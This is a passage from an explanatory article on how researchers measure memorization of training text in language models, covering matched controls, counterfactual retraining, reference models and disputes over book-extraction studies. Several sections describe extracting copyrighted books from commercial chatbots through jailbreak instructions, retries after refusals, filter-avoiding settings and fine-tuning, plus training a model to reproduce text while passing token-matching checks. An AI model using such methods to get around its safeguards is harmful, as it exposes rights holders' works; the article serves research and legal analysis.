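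All 5,000 candidates were in the training data, yet about 97 percent of them failed the fifty-token test. A failed extraction does not show that a text is absent from the model or, if the text's origin is unknown, from the training data.

The controls also allow a fairer comparison of models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be better at predicting text in general, so a higher rate of correct completions does not show that they memorize more. Cooper and colleagues used the same controls to set a separate threshold for each model. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, memorization rates were 7.62 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version, 9.08 percent for the 13-billion version and 11.38 percent for the 32-billion version. At 0.1 percent, the two larger versions were nearly equal, at 3.68 and 3.70 percent.

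### When controls contain training text

A page written after the cutoff can quote older material. Cooper and colleagues found twelve such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, ten of which had some of the highest scores. At the strictest false-positive rate, where the highest control score is the threshold, removing all twelve raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44 percent to 3.06 percent.

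Removing controls can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, so a tester who discarded controls just because they scored high could make almost any candidate pass. Testers should remove a control only with independent evidence that its text existed before the cutoff. Cooper and colleagues required a verified earlier source for each passage they removed. Even so, a tester who searches hardest for earlier sources among the top-scoring controls will tend to find the contamination that lowers the threshold most, so readers need to know how many controls the tester removed and why.

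Contamination isn't a useful concept for very short suffixes, since almost any two-token sequence appears somewhere in older text. For longer suffixes, the training data may contain near-copies that nobody noticed, which is one reason to be careful with claims that models complete text they never trained on.

### Four books and their authors' later books

The Wikipedia experiment estimates a rate for a large population of passages, but a copyright case usually concerns a particular book. For individual books, Cooper and colleagues used a different method, which they call a census. They tested four books from Books3, a pirated collection in Llama 3.1's training data. As a control for each, they used a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff.

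They divided each book into overlapping windows, each with a fifty-token prefix and a fifty-token suffix. Cooper and colleagues introduced this procedure in an earlier study of 200 books, where each window starts ten characters after the previous one. A window's score is the probability that the model produces the suffix when given the prefix. The threshold is the highest score of any window in the later book, excluding quotations from older sources, rounded up to the next power of ten. The memorized share of a book is the fraction of its characters that fall within at least one suffix scoring above the threshold.

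For Llama 3.1 70B, the results were:

| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Threshold | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

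A probability as small as 10⁻²¹ can still be evidence, because it is the product of fifty token probabilities with a geometric mean of about 38 percent. No fifty-token stretch of Dan Brown's own prose in *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability, but suffixes covering more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did.

*Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its windows passed the threshold, and its scores looked the same as those of the later book.

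The census does not provide a false-positive rate, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and so are not independent samples, and because the threshold is the highest score in one control book. A different control book could give a different threshold, and the four thresholds already differ by a factor of a million.

Raising the thresholds is one way to check how much this matters. When Cooper and colleagues multiplied each threshold by 100,000, 55.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still passed. The choice of control affects the exact percentages, but it does not seem to change the finding that the model memorized large parts of these three books.

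Quotations could have distorted the results badly, since a single famous passage quoted in a control book can have a probability close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven" and quotes *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues used the AI model Claude to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and removed a passage only after a person had checked it.

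In the earlier study, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. They checked this cutoff on four books from 2025. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, even with 800-token prefixes. They also tested *We Were Eight Years in Power* on Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and found only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

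These checks supported the 0.1 percent cutoff but suggested it was far stricter than necessary. The census instead uses a threshold measured for each pair of books, so it counts much more of each book as memorized.

### Books with no possible match

Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester cannot use a later one as a control. The tester could use recent detective stories by other authors, or a wide range of English prose, but the conclusion would be weaker. It could show that a Holmes passage was more probable than anything in a set of unseen detective stories, but not that it was more probable than unseen writing by Conan Doyle.

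The looser match matters most for passages just above the threshold. If Conan Doyle's sentences are unusually easy to predict, some passages might exceed it without being memorized. But a fifty-token passage with a probability of one half would be more than twenty orders of magnitude above the highest threshold in the census, and a difference in style is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

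Even a later book by the same author is an imperfect control. The author's style can change, which might make the control harder to predict and the threshold too low. A sequel may also reuse names, places and phrases that the model learned from the earlier book. This makes the control easier to predict and raises the threshold, so the tester may undercount what the model memorized.

### How many attempts a passage would take

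A passage can be well above the threshold and still be practically impossible to obtain. Suppose that a passage has probability p each time a tester enters the same prompt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how many attempts give a chance c of at least one success, set this expression equal to c and solve for n:

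n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

The number of attempts has to be rounded up to a whole number. The Pythia passage with a probability of 16.2 percent takes about six attempts on average to appear, but six attempts give only a 65 percent chance of seeing it, and a 95 percent chance requires 17. When the probability p is small, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/p attempts, so a passage at the 0.1 percent cutoff needs about 3,000.

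The threshold of 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code* corresponds to about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a two-part definition. A passage is *extractably memorized* if:

1. its score is above a threshold set by a matched comparison, and
2. a fixed procedure would produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts.

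For example, a 95 percent chance of extracting a passage at least once in 100,000 attempts requires a probability of at least about 0.00003 per attempt. By that standard, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractably memorized word for word, compared with the 68.5 percent that is memorized. Allowing up to five token edits in each fifty-token suffix raises the extractable share to 18.7 percent.

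The 100,000 attempts are for each passage, not for the whole 12.3 percent. Each attempt begins with the fifty tokens that precede the passage, so the tester must already have the text.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately did not recommend a single budget, because the acceptable risk depends on the information. Someone trying to obtain a credit card number can check each output elsewhere, so one success among many failures may be enough to do harm. A company can make a large budget harder to reach by limiting how many requests each user can send.

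The budget also depends on how the software searches for an output. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at each step and extends the most promising ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) introduced a version that Cooper and colleagues then applied to *The Da Vinci Code*. It used about as much compute as twenty ordinary samples and returned 800 continuations of each prefix, which together contained 10.4 percent of the book word for word, including 1.8 percent that ordinary sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. This is why the second part of the definition refers to a procedure and not just to sampling.

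Luck does not plausibly explain why a model can produce a *Da Vinci Code* passage within 100,000 attempts. Such a passage is at least 10¹⁶ times as probable as the threshold, which no unseen passage in the later book exceeded. People sometimes object that a model that samples at random could eventually produce any text. The formula gives this some support, since a large enough n makes success likely even for passages with tiny probabilities, but the unseen passages would need far more than 100,000 attempts.

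### Why this shows what is stored but not what users see

The tester prompts the model with the fifty tokens that precede each candidate and control text. If the controls are a good match, the prefixes help equally in both sets, and the remaining difference in scores comes from training. A matched comparison can therefore show that a model has stored a text even when the tester has supplied part of it. Adding a query budget also shows whether the model can reproduce the text from that prefix within the budget.

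What the model would do in ordinary use depends on another quantity. The rate at which users see a passage is a sum over all the prompts they might enter:

rate = sum of (how often users enter a prompt × probability of the passage after that prompt)

The conformal test and the census measure the second factor for one kind of prompt, the passage's own preceding text, but not how often anyone enters that text. Suppose a passage has a 50 percent chance of appearing after its fifty-token prefix, and one conversation in ten million contains that prefix. The prefix would then produce the passage in one conversation in twenty million. If nobody entered the prefix, it would contribute nothing to the rate, but the evidence that the model had stored the passage would be just as strong.

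Other prompts might also produce the passage, and they could contribute more or less to it. The Wikipedia and book experiments also used base models, which lack the safety training and output filters of many commercial chatbots.

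## Comparing models trained with and without the text

A matched comparison tests one model on different texts, so it needs unseen text that resembles the passage under test (a Sherlock Holmes story, for example). A tester can instead train some models with the passage and others without it, then give them all the same prompt. Both groups get the same help from the prompt, and the tester doesn't need to find a similar text.

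### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a score for this comparison:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x) | S does not contain x]

Here x is a document, S is a random subset of a larger collection, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. To compute M, the researchers gave the model the correct text up to each point and counted how often its first choice for the next token was right.

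Suppose a tester trains five models. Two are trained on a news report and predict 82 and 78 percent of its tokens correctly, an average of 80. The other three are trained without it and predict 33, 36 and 36 percent, an average of 35. The news report's score is the difference between the averages, 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Suppose also that a web page uses the same template as hundreds of others. Models trained on it predict 91 percent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 88 percent, so its score is only 0.03. An extraction test might well rank the web page as more memorized than the news report, because the models reproduce it more accurately.

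For each of three collections of roughly two million documents, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the collection. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could provide scores for every document in the collection. Training a separate pair of models for every document would take a great deal of compute, and chance differences between training runs would hide the effect of a single document.

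Most of the highest-scoring texts were odd, such as tables, mixed languages and passages in capital letters. An all-capitals announcement by the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and a templated notice about stock options scored 0.04. Some very difficult texts also scored low because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

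Near-duplicates also lower the score. About 38,000 documents in the news collection had at least one, and their scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). A model trained without one copy had often trained on another. Either copy would have been enough, so removing one makes little difference.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how far this can mislead. They trained 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers appeared in only one form, while others also had four near-duplicates, each with one token replaced at random. The near-duplicates cut the average score, measured as a change in the model's prediction error, to about a third (from 1.41 to 0.50). But when they asked the models the questions, the outputs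 scored five times as high on similarity to the true answer when that answer had near-duplicates (0.36 against 0.07).

A low score therefore means that one particular copy made little difference. The model may still have stored the text. To find out, a tester would have to remove every copy and near-copy before retraining.

### Substitutes for retraining

Few people could run this comparison on a large commercial model. Even Llama 3 8B, which is small by current standards, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the score requires many training runs. Outsiders usually lack the training data as well. Researchers have several substitutes that need less compute, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

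One option is to estimate a document's influence on an output. Zhang and colleagues extended their score to measure how much training on one document changes a model's predictions for another, which could help trace an output to its source. An influence function estimates this change without retraining. It uses calculus to approximate how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would affect the prediction. TracIn, which needs less computation, uses several saved versions of the model. For each one, it checks whether the weight changes that would improve the model's prediction of the document would also improve its prediction of the output. Researchers have applied such methods to large language models, but Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that influence functions can be fragile. Estimating influence one document at a time also has the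 same problem with near-duplicates as the score.

Another substitute is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. Stanford AI Lab used one to show that Pythia 6.9B could complete the list of medical abbreviations before its training reached that text. The prompt ended with AST, its full name and the older abbreviation "SGOT". The model spelled out SGOT as "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase", then continued with ALT, its full name and its older abbreviation, SGPT.

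This prompt establishes the format of the list, and the letters of SGOT indicate the words that follow. AST and ALT are also a common pair in liver tests. A model that had learned these terms from other medical texts could therefore complete the list without having seen the list in training.

A failure by an earlier checkpoint would have been harder to interpret, because that checkpoint had less training of every kind. Stanford AI Lab therefore also continued training two copies of the same checkpoint on the same data, except that one copy also saw an added passage at regular intervals. The model needed to see a passage repeatedly before it memorized it word for word. This method isolates the effect of the added passage, but it cannot show what the model stored from an older passage during the original training run.

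### Reference models

A tester who can't retrain the model in question may still be able to train others like it. Cooper and colleagues describe LiRA, a membership test from 2022 that works this way:

1. The tester trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, some with the passage and some without.
2. The tester measures how well each reference model predicts the passage.
3. The tester fits a bell curve to the scores of each group.
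4. The tester compares how likely the score of the model under test is under each curve. If the curve for models trained on the passage fits much better, the tester concludes that this model trained on it too.

A related test, Attack R, ranks the model under test against reference models that never saw the passage, much as a conformal test ranks a passage against controls. With 256 reference models, a ranking cannot support a false-positive rate below 1/256, or about 0.4 percent. LiRA can be set to a rate of 0.1 percent because it fits a bell curve that extends beyond the observed scores, but the reliability of that rate depends on how well the curve fits.

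Both tests assume that, if the model under test had not seen the passage, it would be like another reference model trained without it. This assumption is hard to satisfy for a commercial model whose data and training methods are secret.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use one reference model to measure memorization in bits:

bits memorized = log₂(probability under the model tested / probability under the reference model)

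If the result is negative, it counts as zero. The invented passage in the earlier example had a surprise of 100 bits without training and 30 bits with it, so the result is 70 bits. The measure needs no prompt, so the tester supplies nothing that could produce the output.

The reference model is used to subtract what a good model could work out without memorizing it. For example, a model may give 2¹⁰⁰ correctly because it can do arithmetic, even if the answer was also in its training data. But in the experiments on ordinary text, the reference models had trained on a larger collection that included the tested model's data. If both models had memorized a famous passage equally well, the passage would score zero bits.

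### Removing texts and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, carried out the retraining in full. They used models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded the cases in which it completed the next 25 exactly. There were about 77,000 such cases for the smallest model and 176,000 for the largest.
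3. They removed these fifty-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the prompts.

When the researchers removed only exact copies, which made up 0.05 percent of the training data, the new model still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. Their strictest filter removed any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which eliminated about 31 percent of the training data. The model trained with that filter still completed about 1 percent of the sequences.

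Liu and colleagues randomly chose some of the surviving sequences, searched the original training data for similar texts, and found near-duplicates of every one. Many survivors were standard wording from websites, and others were widely repeated definitions, such as one of dyslexia. After the strictest filter, more of them were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage independently. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the exact-removal design on the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and also found that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

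One surviving sequence came from a website about surnames. The prompt was a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, and the completion contained questions about the McSweeney family's crest and coat of arms. Another surviving sequence had the same questions about the English Ragsdale family. A model that had seen neither page could have learned the wording from pages about other families and copied the surname, the only part specific to the page, from the tester's prompt.

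Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took three texts too recent to have been in the training data of the Gemma 2 models, and very unlikely to have been in that of the Qwen 2.5 models, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each text. With about half the tokens in each copy replaced at random, even a model of 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce one of the texts, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Splitting a text into short chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. A developer could therefore train a model to reproduce a text and still pass a check for matching runs of tokens, although the altered copies together contained the whole text.

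### Do near-duplicates count as training text?

Morris and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that generalization explains all successful extraction when the training set is large enough and has no duplicates. They trained small models on 64-token sequences of web text, with duplicates removed, and prompted them with the first 32 tokens of each sequence. When the training set was very small, the models completed every sequence. As the set grew, the share they completed fell until it almost equalled the share for 10,000 sequences they had not trained on.

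In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues objected to how both studies decided which text was unseen. They count a passage as training text if the training data contain a passage of the same length that differs from it by at most a chosen number of edits. Neither study removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that completes such a sequence may have memorized the near-duplicate, so its success is not evidence against using extraction to detect memorization.

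This is a good answer to anyone who cites the 40 percent figure to argue that models reproduce long passages without storing them. But Liu and colleagues make almost the same point. They say the surviving sequences either have closely similar text in the training data or are easy to predict, and they mainly criticize definitions that rely on matching runs of tokens. The two groups disagree less about what the models did than Cooper and colleagues' reply suggests.

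Two of Liu and colleagues' practical conclusions still hold despite the objection. An exact completion does not prove that a particular document was in the training data, because the model may have learned the passage from quotations or altered copies. A model retrained without a document may also still produce its text. The first conclusion matters to a publisher trying to prove that a company copied a certain file, and the second to anyone who wants a passage removed.

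A tester who counts near-duplicates as training text must also decide how many differences to allow. Suppose the tester uses newly published surname pages as controls for the McSweeney page. If the tester keeps them, they will probably score as high as the McSweeney page, which then won't count as memorized. If the tester removes them as near-duplicates, the threshold may fall far enough for the McSweeney page to count as memorized. It would be clearer to say that the model memorized the template and the prompt supplied the name.

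The objection to Morris and colleagues has a similar effect. If a model completes training text and held-out text at the same rate, a matched comparison also gives no reason to claim that it memorized the training sequences. But equal rates do not show that the model completed the passages by generalizing, because both groups may contain passages with near-duplicates in the training data.

Their result also concerns the average sequence in a collection without duplicates, but ordinary training data contain many copies of popular texts. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings and estimated that models of this type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 29 billion bits, far too little to memorize 15 trillion tokens. But a novel of 100,000 tokens with an average surprise of 5 bits per token would need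 only 500,000 bits, less than 0.002 percent of that capacity. A model can therefore memorize entire novels even if it stores almost nothing specific about most of its training data.

They also predict that for modern models, which train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, a simple membership test based on how well the model predicts a text will do no better than chance on the average text. We can infer little from this about a book that appears in the training data many times.

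### Discounting common sequences

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a correction that requires no retraining. If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", it may do so only because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. They therefore compare the suffix's probability after its own prefix with its average probability after thousands of prefixes chosen at random from the training data:

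ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | random prefix)

A sequence counts as memorized only if the suffix is likely enough after its own prefix and the ratio is high enough. For fifty-token suffixes, the probability must be above 1 in 10,000. For each model, the researchers set the ratio's cutoff to the average ratio for a set of suffixes known to be easy to predict.

In the largest OPT and Llama models the researchers tested, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The percentages were highest for four-token names of people, places and organizations. The researchers also tested 1,000 sequences from a standard extraction challenge, each of which appears only once in the training data. About 40 percent of the sequences labelled memorized were common by this measure. These percentages depend on the cutoff, which does not guarantee any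 particular false-positive rate.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the measure against counterfactual memorization on 50 pairs of prefixes and names from Wikipedia text. For each pair, they retrained a 124-million-parameter model without that exact combination, leaving other mentions of the name in place. The two measures correlated at 0.71, or 0.65 by rank. They are clearly related, but 50 names and a very small model are not enough to show that one can replace the other. Tiwari and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

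A sequence can also be common without being one the model could have guessed. One low-scoring example ends with the name of Leon Jaworski, a special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, which a model could only have learned from its training data. The 55 to 90 percent are thus sequences whose endings are not closely tied to one prefix, but the model may still have stored many of those endings.

The measure can also err in the other direction. Because it averages over unrelated prefixes, it discounts text that is likely after almost any prompt, but not text that is likely because of what the tester put in a particular prompt. XIV is almost certain to follow a prompt that counts from I to XIII in Roman numerals, but very unlikely to follow a random web page, so the ratio would be high and the measure could count the sequence as memorized. The same would probably happen with the list of medical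 abbreviations, even though an earlier checkpoint completed it without having seen it.

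## Extracting books from commercial models

Most of the tests so far need token probabilities, known training data or the means to train more models. Companies that sell access to a chatbot seldom offer any of these, so outsiders usually have only the model's output. In early 2026, two groups published tests on copyrighted books that relied on output alone. One supplied a book's opening words and then only asked for more, while the other fine-tuned the models and supplied a detailed summary of every passage. Both obtained long stretches of the books, but the second group's best-known result, that models can reproduce 85 to 90 percent of a book, depends on a disputed way of counting.

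### An opening sentence and requests for more

Ahmed and colleagues worked in two phases:

1. They took the first sentence or two of a book and split the text in two. They gave the model the first part, with an instruction to continue it word for word. This phase succeeded if the reply contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60 percent of the second part.
2. They then asked the model to continue, again and again, until it refused, wrote something like "THE END" or reached a limit on the number of requests.

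The evaluators supplied only the book's opening words. After that, the model continued from its own output, much as Llama 3.1 70B did when it wrote out the first Harry Potter novel.

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed the altered instructions described earlier, which are a form of jailbreak. For the Harry Potter novel, this took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The best of 10,000 attempts is at most 10,000 times as likely to contain a given text as a single attempt. That factor is about 13 bits, so luck over that many attempts might account for a word or two but not for a chapter.

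"No jailbreak" applies only to the first instruction given to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers also adjusted reply length and other settings for each model, partly because filters had interrupted earlier runs. An ordinary user would be unlikely to make these adjustments.

### How the recall score works

The researchers measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, almost exact passages:

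recall = words matched in long passages / words in the book

A program first finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Only matching words count towards the score, so in one example from *Frankenstein*, six runs joined into a passage of about 150 words added 141.

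Short matches don't count because two accounts of the same scene will share some phrases anyway. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote its own version of a scene from the prologue. Its version shares the phrases "a pale shape" and "A shadow emerged" with the book, but the rest of the wording differs. A score that counted three-word matches would treat this as partial copying.

The score also misses some real copying, such as passages that the model produces out of order. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

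| Model | Jailbreak | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall figures (92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 percent), but the differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

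GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent figure partly reflects its refusals. The model reproduced much of the first chapter, then output a message that the chapter was over and refused to continue. The researchers extracted more text from several books when they supplied the first sentence of every chapter and retried after refusals. They also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT web application, but could not do so reliably through the API.

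The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues chose settings separately for each one and mostly reported the run that produced the most text. They say they are not claiming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorized more than the others. Reporting the best run matters much less when the question is whether a model stored the text, because no choice of settings would make a model produce 9,070 words of a novel nearly verbatim if it had not memorized them.

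### Other books and newer models

The Harry Potter result was unusual. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen older books, mostly ones Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized well. Of the 45 second-phase runs they list, 34 had a recall of 10 percent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounted for eight of the eleven higher scores, including 95.5 percent for *1984* and 70.2 percent for *The Hobbit*, but it reproduced only 2.0 percent of *Beloved* and 0.8 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Recall would probably have been lower for a random selection of books.

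The low scores are partly due to the method. In most runs the model reproduced part of the first chapter and then departed from the book. From then on it was continuing its own invented text, which may not have been a good prompt for the rest of the book.

As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training cutoffs. No model got through the first phase, so the researchers never calculated a recall score for the book. This result is reassuring, but all four models also failed the first phase on *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. Failing this phase therefore doesn't distinguish a book the model never saw from one it saw and did not memorize. A single control book also cannot provide a false-positive rate.

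The evidence for memorization comes mainly from the length of the passages. A passage must have at least 100 matching words to count, more than twice the length researchers usually require. In the comparison of Dan Brown's novels, unseen passages of even fifty tokens had negligible probabilities.

All these figures describe models from 2025. Ahmed and colleagues checked again on 9 December 2025 and found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems, though they do not say which. By then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. Ahmed and colleagues report no results for the models that replaced these four, so their figures do not show how much text a current chatbot would produce.

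### Fine-tuning models to expand summaries

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, supplied much more. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who removed texts and retrained.) They proceeded as follows:

1. They divided an author's books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each excerpt in about half as many words, keeping the sentences in order.
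2. They fine-tuned a model on these pairs, so that it learned to turn a summary into prose in the author's style.
3. They summarized a different book in the same way, gave each summary to the fine-tuned model 100 times and compared the outputs with the book.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 and tested them on 81 books by 47 authors. The fine-tuning data did not include the test book, so a model that recalled the book's wording must have learned it before fine-tuning.

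Their main measure is book memorization coverage:

coverage = words of the book inside at least one matching run / words in the book

A run can be as short as five consecutive words. The program pools the matches from all the outputs and counts a match with any part of the book, even if the prompt summarized a different part. It removes any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, and keeps the rest of the run if at least five words remain. The project page for *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gives the same two limits.

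Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36 percent, and its longest exact run in any single output was 26 words. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author, coverage reached about 60 percent for some books.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. GPT-4o reached 79 percent coverage of *The Hunger Games* and produced a run of 467 words from it. The abstract's figure of 85 to 90 percent refers to the best cases, such as *Sapiens* with Gemini 2.5 Pro (85.1 percent). *Coraline* with GPT-4o was higher, at 91.9 percent. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results. Because the models trained on Murakami reproduced text from books by many other authors, learning the test author's style cannot explain the results.

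### How summaries leak a book's wording

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), A. Feder Cooper, one of the researchers behind the Ahmed study, disputed the coverage figures after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about citing them. Cooper's main objections are that five words are too few, that the summaries may supply the matching words, and that the study has no control books published after the models were trained.

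The first objection is easy to check with some arithmetic. Suppose that a five-word phrase would fit at some point in a passage and that a model gives each word a probability of 50 percent. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. With 100 attempts, the chance that it appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

With the same word probabilities, the chance of a 37-word run appearing in 100 attempts would be less than one in a billion. Cooper gives 37 words, or about 50 tokens, as the usual minimum for claiming extraction.

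The coverage score gives short phrases further chances to match. For a book of 100,000 words, 100 outputs per excerpt total about ten million words, all of which the program compares with the whole book. According to Cooper, if a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, one match marks all six places as covered.

The summaries make some of these matches much more likely. Liu and colleagues say their prompts contain "no actual book text", but they also say they had to remove overlaps because the summaries often contain exact phrases from the book. Their summary of the opening of *Coraline* names two retired actresses and their dogs, mentions a mouse circus and includes the words "in the flat below Coraline's", which are in the novel.

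Removing overlaps of five words catches that phrase but not shorter pieces that the model puts back together. In an example Cooper invented, a summary mentions Frodo and "his companion Sam", who decide one night "to go down to the marsh". The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book. Its longest overlap with the summary is four words, "down to the marsh", so all eight count as memorized.

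This is prompt leakage, as with the search whose prompt included words from Jalen Brunson's sentence. Here the prompt also gives the order of events, which makes it easier to guess where each word belongs. Cooper found that the released code for GPT-4o also instructs the model to use every sentence of the summary, in order, without leaving out any detail.

The results suggest that coverage is a poor guide to memorization. After fine-tuning on Murakami, DeepSeek V3.1 reached 27 percent coverage of *Midnight's Children* and 38 percent of *The Love Hypothesis*. Its longest run was 266 words from *Midnight's Children* but only 16 from *The Love Hypothesis*, so the evidence of memorization is much weaker for the book with higher coverage. Cooper counts 24 of 243 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20 and 51 percent and no run longer than 20 words within the excerpt that the model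 was asked to write.

### What the synthetic stories rule out

Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. If practice at expanding summaries were enough to produce high coverage, it should not matter which text the models practised on. They therefore fine-tuned the models on stories written by a machine and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Coverage | Longest run in one output |
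|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Murakami's novels | 72.3% | 425 words |

The test book and its summaries were the same each time, so the Murakami result depends on what the model practises on, and not only on the summaries and practice at the task. Fine-tuning on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami.

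But the abstract's phrase for the synthetic result, "near-zero extraction", fits only GPT-4o's long runs. GPT-4o's coverage tripled, to 19.4 percent. Cooper points out that this percentage cannot be close to zero in a control if, in the main experiment, it would mean that a model has memorized almost a fifth of a book. After the same fine-tuning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 28.2 percent coverage and a run of 64 words, and DeepSeek V3.1 had 20.3 percent coverage and a run of 90 words.

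Subtracting the 19.4 percent from 72.3, as if it were the false-positive rate, would also be wrong. Runs of 64 and 90 words suggest that the synthetic stories brought out some real memorization in the other two models, so part of GPT-4o's 19.4 percent may be memorization too. But the rate of false matches may be higher after fine-tuning on novels. Cooper suggests that literary prose could make a model better at turning a detailed summary into wording like a real book's.

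Using the unmodified GPT-4o as a baseline has a similar problem. It tends to write in an ornate style of its own (one sample begins "In the afternoon light filtering through Marianne's kitchen"), so it may share fewer everyday phrases with a novel than a model that has learned to write like a novelist.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between Woolf and the synthetic stories to the models' earlier training, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. They think that fine-tuning on familiar text restores a model's access to other text it has stored. This is plausible, but Woolf's novels also differ from the stories in style and complexity. Fine-tuning on human-written novels that the models had never seen would help separate the two explanations.

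The most useful missing experiment is a simpler one. The researchers could have kept the Murakami fine-tuning and tested on novels published after the models were trained, as in the matched comparisons described earlier. If GPT-4o had covered 40 percent of such a novel, its 79 percent for *The Hunger Games* would still stand out, but its 43 percent for *The Love Hypothesis* would be almost no evidence of memorization. Cooper accepts that short matches could in principle support a claim of memorization if a control like this showed how many to expect by chance.

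Cooper sent the lead author comments in March 2026, before the paper came out, including one about the missing costs. The abstract that Liu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still has both the 85 to 90 percent figure and the phrase "near-zero extraction". Without suitable controls, the coverage figures do not establish how much of any book these models have memorized.

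### Why the long runs are better evidence

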